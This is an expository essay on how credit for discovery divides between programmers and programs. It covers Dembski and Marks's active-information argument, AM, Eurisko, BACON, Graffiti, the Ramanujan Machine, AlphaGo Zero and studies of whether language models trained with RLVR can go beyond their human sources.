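The argument depends on the assumption that the available searches average out to blind guessing. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, prove that this holds if every possible way of spreading probability over the options is weighted equally. They also show that good searches are then usually far rarer than p/q. With 1,000 options and one target, the share of searches that succeed at least half the time is (1/2)⁹⁹⁹. Finding one by a blind draw has a difficulty of 999 bits, compared with about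 10 bits for the original problem.

The mathematics looks right, but it describes someone who draws a search from a collection in which almost all are useless. This is the no-free-lunch average again, applied to the choice of a search. Dembski and Marks justify it by the *principle of insufficient reason*, under which a person with no relevant knowledge should treat all possibilities as equally likely. But not knowing how searches arise is no evidence that every possible search is equally likely to arise, though assuming so may be a sensible way to bet.

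The same article also claims that an arbitrary assumption about the target makes a search worse than blind guessing on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, since one would expect the performances to be equal. The claim holds only because the article averages logarithms. Suppose one of two boxes holds a coin, and a searcher opens the left box three quarters of the time. If the coin is equally likely to be in either box, the searcher succeeds half the time, as a blind guesser would. But the active information is +0.58 bits when the coin is on the left and −1 bit when it is on the right, so its average is negative.

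### From the theorem to a designer

Dembski and Marks use these results to argue that evolution needs an intelligent source. They reason that evolution has a great deal of active information because it finds organisms that blind guessing would never find. That information must come from somewhere, such as an environment that rewards the right small changes. But finding a suitable environment among all possible ones is at least as hard as the original search, so the environment needs a source too, and so on. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, Felsenstein quotes Marks's conclusion that this regress points to "an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer". Dembski has since listed three options for the ultimate source in *Irreducible Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future: information built in at the start, brute chance and "irreducible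 intelligence".

Campbell's successors thought the regress of generators ends in blind guesses and selection. Dembski and Marks disagree, arguing that selection only moves information from the environment into the organism. Dembski now presents this as a law of nature. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares it to the second law of thermodynamics because both limit what can happen.

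Even if the theorem is correct, it does not follow that an intelligence was responsible for a successful search. The theorem shows that a good search is improbable if every possible search is equally likely. From a good search, one can infer that some searches were more likely than others. To infer an intelligence, one would also have to show that nothing else could have made them more likely.

### The reply from the structure of the world

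Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English think that ordinary biology and physics make some searches more likely than others. They did not dispute the theorems, but they objected that the collection of possible searches includes "downright crazy" ones, such as searches that prefer less fit organisms or ignore fitness altogether. Once organisms reproduce, some more successfully than others, most of those searches are ruled out.

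Their other point is about physics. A *fitness surface* assigns a fitness to every possible genome, and two genomes are neighbours if a single mutation separates them. A stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long has about 10⁶⁰² possible versions. If fitnesses were scattered among them at random, changing one letter would do as much harm, on average, as changing all 1,000. And if two mutations were each harmful alone, an organism with both would be fitter than one with neither about a quarter of the time.

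In real organisms, by contrast, a single mutation often leaves a protein working, while replacing every letter of the DNA would be a disaster. Felsenstein argues that this is because physical influences generally weaken with distance. A gene that acts in a growing toenail interacts little with one that guides nerves in the ear, because they act in different places and probably at different times. So neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitnesses, and a population can increase its fitness in small steps. Evolution is then in Bob's position, in a world where neighbouring boxes tend to match.

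Winston Ewert, a computer scientist who works with Dembski and Marks, agreed in a reply quoted in *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* that weak long-range interactions should make the surface somewhat smoother than chance would, and that this would be "a source of some active information". But he doubted it would be enough to account for living things. He admitted that he had no proof of this, and said that Felsenstein had no proof of the opposite. He also said that in the computer models he had studied, the smoothness came from the programmers' purposes and not from anything like physics.

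The title of that post exaggerates in suggesting that Ewert had conceded everything. Felsenstein and English had granted that the theorems may well be true, and that evolution would do badly on a random surface. Ewert had granted that physics supplies some of what evolution needs, but not that it supplies enough. Experiments on proteins, RNA and genomes will have to show how much it supplies, and the two sides have partly moved on to that question. In a 2026 paper discussed in the critics' forum thread *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, Ewert and the biologist Douglas Axe argue that the way RNA sequences map to structures is of limited help to evolution.

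Ewert's concession still seriously weakens the argument for a designer, which needed active information to be a sign of intelligence wherever it appeared. If physics can supply some active information, then finding it in a search no longer shows what kind of source it came from. Dembski can ask why the laws of physics are so helpful. Felsenstein expects him to, but leaves that question to cosmologists. The theorem doesn't help answer it, because nobody knows what range of laws was possible or how likely each one was.

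### How much did the programmer supply?

Everyone agrees that a designed machine has a designer, so it is reasonable to ask how much of a program's success the designer supplied. Dawkins supplied nearly all of his program's success through the scoring rule. In other programs, the designer's contribution is harder to spot. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* argues from experience in computer science that evolutionary algorithms work well only under demanding conditions, and only if someone has tuned the details carefully. A report that a solution "evolved" in a computer may leave out a lot of human work.

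But active information does not show who supplied the bits or when. Dembski and Marks mention a safecracker who listens to the tumblers while turning the dial. They count this as information about the structure of the search, and it does improve the odds. But the safecracker only needed to know beforehand that locks of this kind click, and got the combination from the lock during the search.

The same is true of the hidden 20-bit string. Testing one position at a time has 15.7 bits of active information compared with twenty blind guesses, but when the string records how compounds react with an enzyme, those bits come from the compounds. According to Mind Matters (2025), a site sympathetic to Dembski, nothing can solve a complex problem unless it contains the necessary information or can reach it. This is probably true if information within reach is enough, but then it doesn't imply that anyone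 supplied the information in advance.

The measure can help divide the credit for the pi formula. There are about 10⁵² strings of 40 symbols from an alphabet of 20, so finding a particular formula of that length takes about 173 bits. Borwein and Plouffe's template, with whole-number coefficients from −4 to 4, leaves 387 million combinations, or 28.5 bits. By this measure, people supplied about 144 bits by choosing the template, and the computation supplied the other 28.5, which those people did not have.

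These figures depend on the baseline. If the formula could have had 60 symbols, the total would rise to 259 bits and people's share to about 231, even though nobody had done anything differently. No starting set of formulas is obviously correct, and the same is true of most open-ended problems.

Comparing two versions of the same program is safer than comparing a program with blind guessing, because it doesn't require deciding how many formulas were possible. Dembski and Marks allow any search to serve as the baseline. Suppose a program solves 1 in 1,000 problems without a certain hand-written heuristic and half with it. The heuristic is then worth log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, on those problems.

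## In earlier discovery programs, whose knowledge was it?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks that discovery programs get their knowledge from their programmers. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, the interviewer asked him about programs that reduce complex patterns to simple regularities. He answered that in such cases "the knowledge has been programmed beforehand, although perhaps not deliberately". A programmer who decides which data are relevant is already pointing the program towards an answer.

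In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch uses this to judge whether a program thinks. His criterion, quoted in the reading notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, is whether the designer or the program created the knowledge in the output. He has the same doubt about simulated evolution. A program may vary and select its candidates as claimed, and yet all the knowledge in the result may come from its developer.

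Unlike Samuel, Deutsch does not think this is true of every possible machine. He believes the laws of physics allow a computer to do whatever a brain can do, but that nobody has yet worked out how to program one to do so. His charge is therefore about particular programs, and their histories can count for or against it.

### A list of answers and a test

Deutsch also has an argument about why such a program is hard to write. A programmer who wants to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can specify the right output for every input in advance. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay, Deutsch argues that this can't be done for new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the programmers were given a list of acceptable explanations, none would be new, because somebody would already have thought of them. Without a list, the programmers would need an algorithm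 that creates explanations, and nobody knows how to write one without first making the discovery themselves and hiding it in the program.

He is right about lists, but a test doesn't have to list the answers that will pass it. For example, a program can check proposed factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 by multiplying them. A program could also check a theory of dark matter against how fast stars orbit in galaxies and how strongly galaxies bend light, even if the programmer had no idea which theory would pass.

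Programs often pass such tests in ways that nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects anecdotes from researchers whose simulated organisms behaved unexpectedly. The American computer artist Karl Sims, for example, selected simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that moved fast by falling over. Sims had supplied the test, but he had neither devised nor wanted this solution.

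Deutsch in effect replies to this in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He accepts that a person's quest for understanding is a kind of search, but says it has no predetermined objective. People change their idea of what they are looking for as they go, and no fixed criterion identifies a true explanation. This is a fair point about explanations, since a formula could fit every measurement of dark matter and still explain nothing. But it does not apply to factors, formulas, inequalities or games, for which people can state a good test beforehand. Most of the famous discovery programs worked on such problems.

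### AM and the numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s. His *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reports that he gave it about a hundred incomplete concepts from set theory, such as union, and 250 heuristics for deciding what to define and study next. AM started with no concept of number and could not prove anything. In one hour it came up with the natural numbers, arithmetic and the statement that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

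Ken Haase, then a researcher at MIT, partly rebuilt AM to find out how it had done this. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces the numbers back to a definition of equal lists that Lenat supplied. In the programming language Lisp, such a definition takes a few lines. Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal too. Without the part about first items, the procedure checks only that both lists run out together, so it tests whether they are the same length.

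AM had a rule called CANONIZE, which looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every item with the letter T, so a list of five items became T, T, T, T, T. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them "Numbers".

The later steps were less contrived. AM found that some numbers, but not most, have exactly two divisors. One of its heuristics was to make a new concept out of any such partial overlap, which in this case produced the primes. Another heuristic was to restrict a known operation to an interesting special case. AM restricted addition to primes, found even numbers among the results, and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

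Haase's account supports Deutsch about the numbers but counts against him about the primes. CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of simple changes to a list. AM used it once, for the most important step in the run, which makes it look a lot like an answer its programmer put in without meaning to. But the heuristics that led AM to the primes and Goldbach's conjecture contain nothing specific to primes and apply to any concept.

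Outsiders had difficulty checking any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of impressive AI work whose techniques remained obscure. Lenat agreed with much of their criticism. He had published 243 rules, but in the code they formed about 150 pieces, some very large, and he admitted that he had not described them in enough detail. This matters for dividing the credit, because a large piece of undescribed code could easily contain knowledge from the programmer that readers can't see.

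### Why Lisp helped

Lenat later gave a more interesting reason to credit AM with less of the knowledge. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) concludes that AM's representation of its concepts had been crucial. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that AM's basic actions were small changes to Lisp code, which often produced useful mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are deeply related. The step from equal lists to lists of the same size is an example. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to heuristics written in Lisp, the new heuristics were almost always useless or worse.

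Part of AM's helpful bias came from John McCarthy, who designed Lisp in the late 1950s and built ideas from the foundations of mathematics into it. McCarthy did not put the primes into Lisp, but a program that altered code in a less mathematical language might never have found them.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich (1987) complained in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, that Lenat had offered three explanations for what AM could and couldn't do, and that nobody had tested any of them. Lenat had credited the heuristics in his thesis and the representation in the paper with Brown. In a paper with Edward Feigenbaum, he had said that the programs stalled because they lacked common knowledge about the world.

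Dietterich suspected that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He thought AM's operations for building new concepts happened to produce a great many interesting ones, so trying everything would have worked nearly as well. There was already some evidence for this. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied a set of such operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other concepts.

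His complaint suggests a *removal test* for assigning credit, which AI researchers call an ablation. We take out one thing the designers built in, run the program again with the same amount of computing, and see what is lost. If AM had still found the primes without its heuristics, the heuristics would deserve little of the credit. Shen's result is suggestive but isn't quite this test, because he wrote his own operations and presumably knew which concepts he hoped to reach.

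### Eurisko's fleet

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own heuristics. He entered it in the 1981 American championship of the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. The rules fill more than a hundred pages, and nobody on the project had ever played the game.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It turned these differences into general rules, such as a preference for more armour, and used the rules to narrow its next round of changes.

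After many such rounds, the fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the championship. The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

Some of the loopholes were odd. In this game, a hit on a ship's crew reduces their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

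It is hard to argue that Lenat had put this fleet into the program, because he had put in nearly the opposite. The game's designers had run their own computer analysis, which also favoured about twenty huge ships. Still, a person could have come up with the winning design, since the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar, though less extreme.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won without the other. He went through Eurisko's results after every twelve hours or so of computer time, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked.

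Those two statements don't fit together very well. If neither could have won alone, removing either one loses the championship, so the removal test gives each full credit. The test can show that a contribution was necessary, but it can't divide the credit into shares that add up to 100%. Lenat's 60% was an impression, and it perhaps understated the program's contribution, since he also said that the program had come up with all the innovative designs.

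### BACON and Kepler's third law

Pat Langley wrote the first version of BACON in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon. Its best-known result was Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. Three of BACON's rules are enough to find it:

- If a quantity is the same in every case, propose that as a law.
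- If two quantities rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.

The table applies them to three imaginary planets with convenient numbers.

| Quantity | Planet A | Planet B | Planet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| P | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D²/P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and finds that D³/P² is always 1, which is Kepler's third law.

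BACON's rules contain nothing about planets, and the program used the same approach to find laws about gases and electric circuits. But in 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that BACON had been given exactly the two quantities it needed. They thought that Kepler, who took years to find his law, could have found it in a few hours from a list of those quantities. Simon's own research partly supports them. He and Yulin Qin gave students the columns of numbers without saying what they measured, and a few of the students found the law.

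BACON is the clearest case of a programmer supplying knowledge by choosing the relevant data, as Deutsch described. The removal test would take away that choice. If an astronomer had recorded twenty quantities for each planet, a computer could easily try all 190 pairs. The bigger problem is that distance from the Sun would be among those quantities only if somebody already thought that planets go round the Sun. Copernicus supplied that idea, and none of BACON's three rules could have replaced it.

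Langley and Simon could reply that they set out to model only one part of discovery, finding a law in data that someone has already collected. BACON did that part, but crediting it with all of Kepler's work would be a mistake.

### Graffiti's rule for keeping a conjecture

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, began writing Graffiti in the mid-1980s. The program makes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Fajtlowicz gave it definitions of many numerical properties of graphs and a collection of example graphs. Graffiti combined the properties into inequalities and had to select the ones worth keeping.

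Producing true inequalities is easy, but most of them are dull. Fajtlowicz's solution, which he called the Dalmatian heuristic, is to keep a new conjecture only if

1. it holds for every graph in the collection, and
2. for at least one of those graphs, it gives a tighter limit than every conjecture kept so far.

For example, suppose the program is searching for an upper limit on a graph's *independence number*, the largest number of points that can be chosen with no two of them joined. Let n be the number of points, d the smallest number of lines meeting at any point, and m the size of the largest set of lines with no shared endpoints. The collection contains a triangle, a path of four points, and a star with three points joined to a central one.

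| Quantity | Triangle | Path | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| n − 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| n/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| n − d | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| n − m | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The program first tries n − 1 and keeps it because it is never too low. It rejects n/2, which is too low for the star. It keeps n − d, which is tighter than n − 1 for the triangle, and can now drop n − 1, which is no longer the best limit for any graph. It also keeps n − m, which is tighter for the path.

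At least one of the two surviving limits now gives the exact answer for each of the three graphs, so no new conjecture can pass the second condition. The program stops until someone adds another graph. A pentagon would work, because its independence number is 2 and both limits give 3.

Both limits in this small example are true and easy to prove. Some of the best mathematicians in the field, including Paul Erdős, worked on Graffiti's real conjectures. One early conjecture was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the graph's independence number, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

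Fajtlowicz chose the properties and the graphs, and decided which conjectures to circulate. Mathematicians who refuted a conjecture also contributed, since each counterexample was a new graph for the collection. But it is hard to see how anyone had supplied the program with Chung's theorem, which people had to work to prove after the program proposed it. The rule for keeping conjectures isn't specific to graphs, since Craig Larson and Nico Van Cleemput later based a new program on it and obtained conjectures in several areas of mathematics.

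### The Ramanujan Machine

In 2021 a team from the Technion in Israel published the Ramanujan Machine, which looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. They named it after the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down many remarkable formulas without proofs. One of its results is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

Cutting off the right-hand side after the 4, the 5, the 6 and the 7 gives 4, 3.8, 3.7857 and 3.7845. The left-hand side is about 3.7844.

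One of the team's methods starts with two long lists, one of simple expressions involving the constant and one of continued fractions (nested fractions like the one above) whose terms follow simple patterns. The program computes each entry to about ten digits and looks for values that appear in both lists. With a million entries in each list, comparing every pair would take a trillion comparisons, but indexing one list reduces this to a million lookups.

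Among a trillion pairs, about a hundred would agree to ten digits by chance if the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. So the program recomputes the matches to many more digits and discards those that no longer agree. As in the pi search of 1995, people supplied the template and the digits of the constant, and the program found the particular numbers.

Critics mainly disputed whether the formulas were new. The number theorist Frank Calegari argued that the team had greatly oversold results that followed easily from classical ones. Robert Dougherty-Bliss and Doron Zeilberger wrote a program that could find and prove infinite families of such formulas. But others of the team's formulas, including some for a number called Catalan's constant, had no known proof in 2021.

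Calegari's objection about the value of the work is serious, but it differs from Deutsch's, because programmers can know a classical theorem without knowing every formula that follows from it.

### AlphaGo Zero

People have had to argue about the credit for all of these programs because hardly anyone reran them with something important removed. DeepMind did this with its programs for the board game Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had first learned to imitate human experts from records of their games. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

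AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network, which takes as input the current position, a short history of recent positions and whose turn it is. The network outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and an estimate, v, of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It starts with random settings, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 lines of play. At each step along a line, it favours moves that have led to good positions so far, moves that the network considers probable, and moves that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate v to update the score of every move that led there. The share of the search that each move receives, π, is usually a better guide than the network's probabilities.

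In *self-play*, the program uses this search to choose the moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. The result, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term is smaller when the network's estimate is closer to the actual result. The second is smallest when its probabilities match the search, so if the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent 60% of its effort there, training pushes the probability up towards 60%. The last term discourages large values of the network's internal settings, θ, and c is a small constant. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

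Here it is unusually easy to trace each generator back to the one before it. Each network's helpful bias comes from searches and results in earlier games, and the first of those games, played only a few days before, began with random moves.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a much stronger program that had first trained on human games.

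These matches are imperfect removal tests because other things had also changed. The version that beat Lee used an older network design, and Master also relied on features of the position that people had chosen by hand. DeepMind ran a closer comparison by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-play version was beating it within a day of training.

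So removing the human games did not reduce the program's final strength, but it was much weaker without the search. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without the search, the network played whichever move it gave the highest probability, and was rated 3,055.

### What the designers still supplied

AlphaGo Zero was not free of human contributions. DeepMind supplied

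- the exact rules of Go, including the scoring, which the program used to work out where each move led and who had won;
- a type of network that suits patterns on a grid;
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, which gave the program eight positions to learn from for every one it played;
- the search procedure, the training target and settings tuned in earlier runs;
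- enough specialised hardware to play millions of games.

The next program, AlphaZero, removed some of these human contributions. It used the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and no longer took advantage of symmetry, which chess and shogi lack. It still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, though it had far more computing power for training. In a 1,000-game chess match with Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero removed the rules from the search as well and learned to predict the consequences of moves. It played about as well as AlphaZero, although people still had to supply the legal moves and results for the games it actually played.

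None of the remaining items is Go strategy. During its training, AlphaGo Zero found several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and later preferred variations of its own. It was slow to learn ladders, a long zigzag capture that human beginners learn almost at once. Anyone copying human lessons, on purpose or by accident, would have taught ladders first.

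Deutsch has a different objection to programs of this kind. He told TNO that a human chess champion can write a book about how they won, while a program that beats the champion cannot, because it doesn't know what it has done. In the 2019 essay, he adds that chess programs have improved only by focusing ever more narrowly on a fixed goal. Both remarks may be fair, but they concern what kind of knowledge the program has, and they give no reason to think that its programmers had that knowledge first.

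### What removal cannot settle

Without the rules of Go, AlphaGo Zero would have had nothing to learn, so by the removal test the rules were essential. But whoever devised them need not have known how to play well. The test measures how much a program depends on an input, so we still have to examine what the input contained. The rules of Go and BACON's table of distances were both indispensable, but the rules only determine who has won, whereas the table already specified which quantities mattered.

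The result of removing a part also depends on what can replace it. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because self-play replaced them, though this took millions of extra games. If it had been limited to a few thousand games, it would have played hopelessly and the human records would have looked essential.

The choice of problem is the hardest human contribution to remove. DeepMind picked games with exact rules and a definite winner, which a computer can play millions of times in a few days. A chemist has to wait for each experiment, and a theorist of dark matter may not know what a satisfactory explanation would look like. AlphaGo Zero can't work without a fast, reliable test, so no rerun can show how much of its success came from choosing a problem that had one.

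## Can a model trained on human writing go beyond what people wrote?

AlphaGo Zero reached its full strength without any human games, whereas a large language model starts with a huge collection of text that people wrote. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict each *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Training lowers the model's loss by raising the probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next. The result of this stage is a *base model*.

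This procedure doesn't reward a model for being right. If a million essays contain the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by repeating it. So people often conclude that a language model can imitate the people whose writing it learned from but never outdo them.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that this conclusion confuses imitating people with predicting them. Predicting what a particular person wrote next can take more skill than writing it did. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the line "8,616,460,799 = 89,681 × 96,079" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor Jevons's number to predict what follows the equals sign. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers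 are similar, because their writers recorded what had already happened and the model has to predict it.

The argument shows that the training target is not limited by human ability, because a model could always lower its loss further by understanding more than the authors did. But it doesn't show that training will take a model that far, and Yudkowsky did not expect a model to succeed with large primes.

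A model's writing also does not show everything it can predict. A model that can predict a weak chess player's blunder lowers its loss by doing so. If someone then lets the model continue the game, it will play the blunder too.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the claim that an imitator cannot beat its sources. Suppose several experts answer the same range of questions, each contributes equally to the data, and a learner matches their combined output exactly. The learner's probabilities are then the average of the experts', so its expected score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the learner scores 60.

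The proof assumes that the model chooses its answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned. In practice, a setting called *temperature* controls this choice. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the learned probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable option.

Suppose a chess position has one good move and twelve bad ones. Players find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise choose among the bad ones at random, so each bad move has a probability of 5%. A model that has learned these probabilities also finds the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, it picks the most common move every time, which is the good one here because the players' mistakes are spread over twelve moves. If most players make the same mistake, the model will instead make that mistake every time.

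To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 50 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network, on games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the other two had limits of 1300 and 1500. The models read games as strings of characters and were not given the rules, the players' ratings or the positions of the pieces. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

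At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On the similar Elo scale, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% of the points. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 never surpassed the players it was trained on.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because better players' mistakes are less varied. In common positions, the players in that model's data did choose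 from a narrower range of moves.

They also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not. That seems right, because many of the players it learned from would probably have found most of its good moves on a better day, although none of them could play whole games that well.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on factual questions. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places, so the model could not have learned the facts beforehand. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

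A model can also beat its sources if they write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than chemists do, so a model that predicts what usually follows a legal question will mostly give lawyers' answers. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this can work only if the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is greater than zero. Here r is how well an expert answers a question, and g is that expert's share of the writing on it.

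Neither method gives an answer that no expert had. To give one, a model has to combine what different experts know. One expert may know which company a person works for, and another which city the company is in. Neither expert can name the city where the person works, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can generalise this way if the rule for combining facts is simpler than a list of all the combinations.

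People have made discoveries by connecting published findings. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had published the suggestion that fish oil might help these people. A model that made this connection would have gone beyond what people wrote, though the idea would have remained a conjecture until somebody tested it on patients.

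### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

If Campbell was right, there should be variation and selection somewhere in the history of these abilities. The obvious place to look is *gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a network during training. It calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

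w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope and η is a small step size. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is (w − 3)² and η is 0.1. Starting from w = 0, the slope is −6, so w moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08, and it continues towards 3, where the loss is lowest.

Nielson and Elton (2021) argue in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* that deep learning consists of two nested loops of variation and selection. In the outer loop, people start a network with random parameters, try different settings for its training and keep what works. In the inner loop, gradient descent moves from one set of parameters to a better one until the loss stops falling. To count the inner loop as variation and selection, they drop the requirement that variation be blind and require only that a process produce variants by any means and retain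 the better ones over time.

But a gradient points towards improvement, so the variants in the inner loop are directed. Gabora objects that biased variation leaves less for selection to explain, and this objection is strongest here because the test itself determines the next candidate. Ordinary gradient descent also has nothing to select from, since it produces only one candidate at each step and moves to it even if the loss goes up.

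A defender could reply that random mutation would lead in the same direction. Let ε be a random change to the parameters, drawn from a bell curve in every direction, and let σ be a small number that sets its size. Then

E[ε × (L(w + σε) − L(w))]/σ ≈ ∇L(w)

where E means the average over many random changes. So if we try many small mutations and give each one weight according to its effect on the loss, their average recovers the gradient. Gradient descent gets from one calculation what selection would need a vast number of trials to find.

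The mathematics is right, but two methods can reach the same result in different ways. Gradient descent is more like Cziko's locksmith, who files a key to fit the marks the lock leaves on it. Nielson and Elton themselves mention some learning that involves no variants, such as using the normal equations to calculate the best straight line through a set of points directly. They conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to think variation and selection is the only way to create knowledge.

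It seems best to treat the inner loop as guidance that comes from the text, which records what people had already tried and thought worth keeping. On this view, much of a base model's bias comes from selection, most of which people did before training began.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Selection in the ordinary sense comes in at a later stage of training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a model attempts problems and an automatic check decides which attempts to encourage. A common version works like this:

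1. The training program picks a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, often eight. It draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Each attempt receives an *advantage*, (r − m)/s, where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation.
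5. Gradient descent makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.
6. The altered model attempts the next problems.

If two attempts out of eight are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

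This is much closer to Campbell's procedure. The attempts supply the variation, the checker selects among them, and the altered parameters retain what passed. The base model's bias makes sensible steps more likely than nonsense, so the attempts have some direction, but they are still blind in the weak sense that nobody knows beforehand which will pass. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy, since the checker needs only the final answer or a set of tests.

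### When base models overtake trained ones

The model can earn a reward only for a solution it produces. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only increases how often it produces solutions it could already produce.

Their measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

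pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models given further training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures did better than their base models when allowed one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

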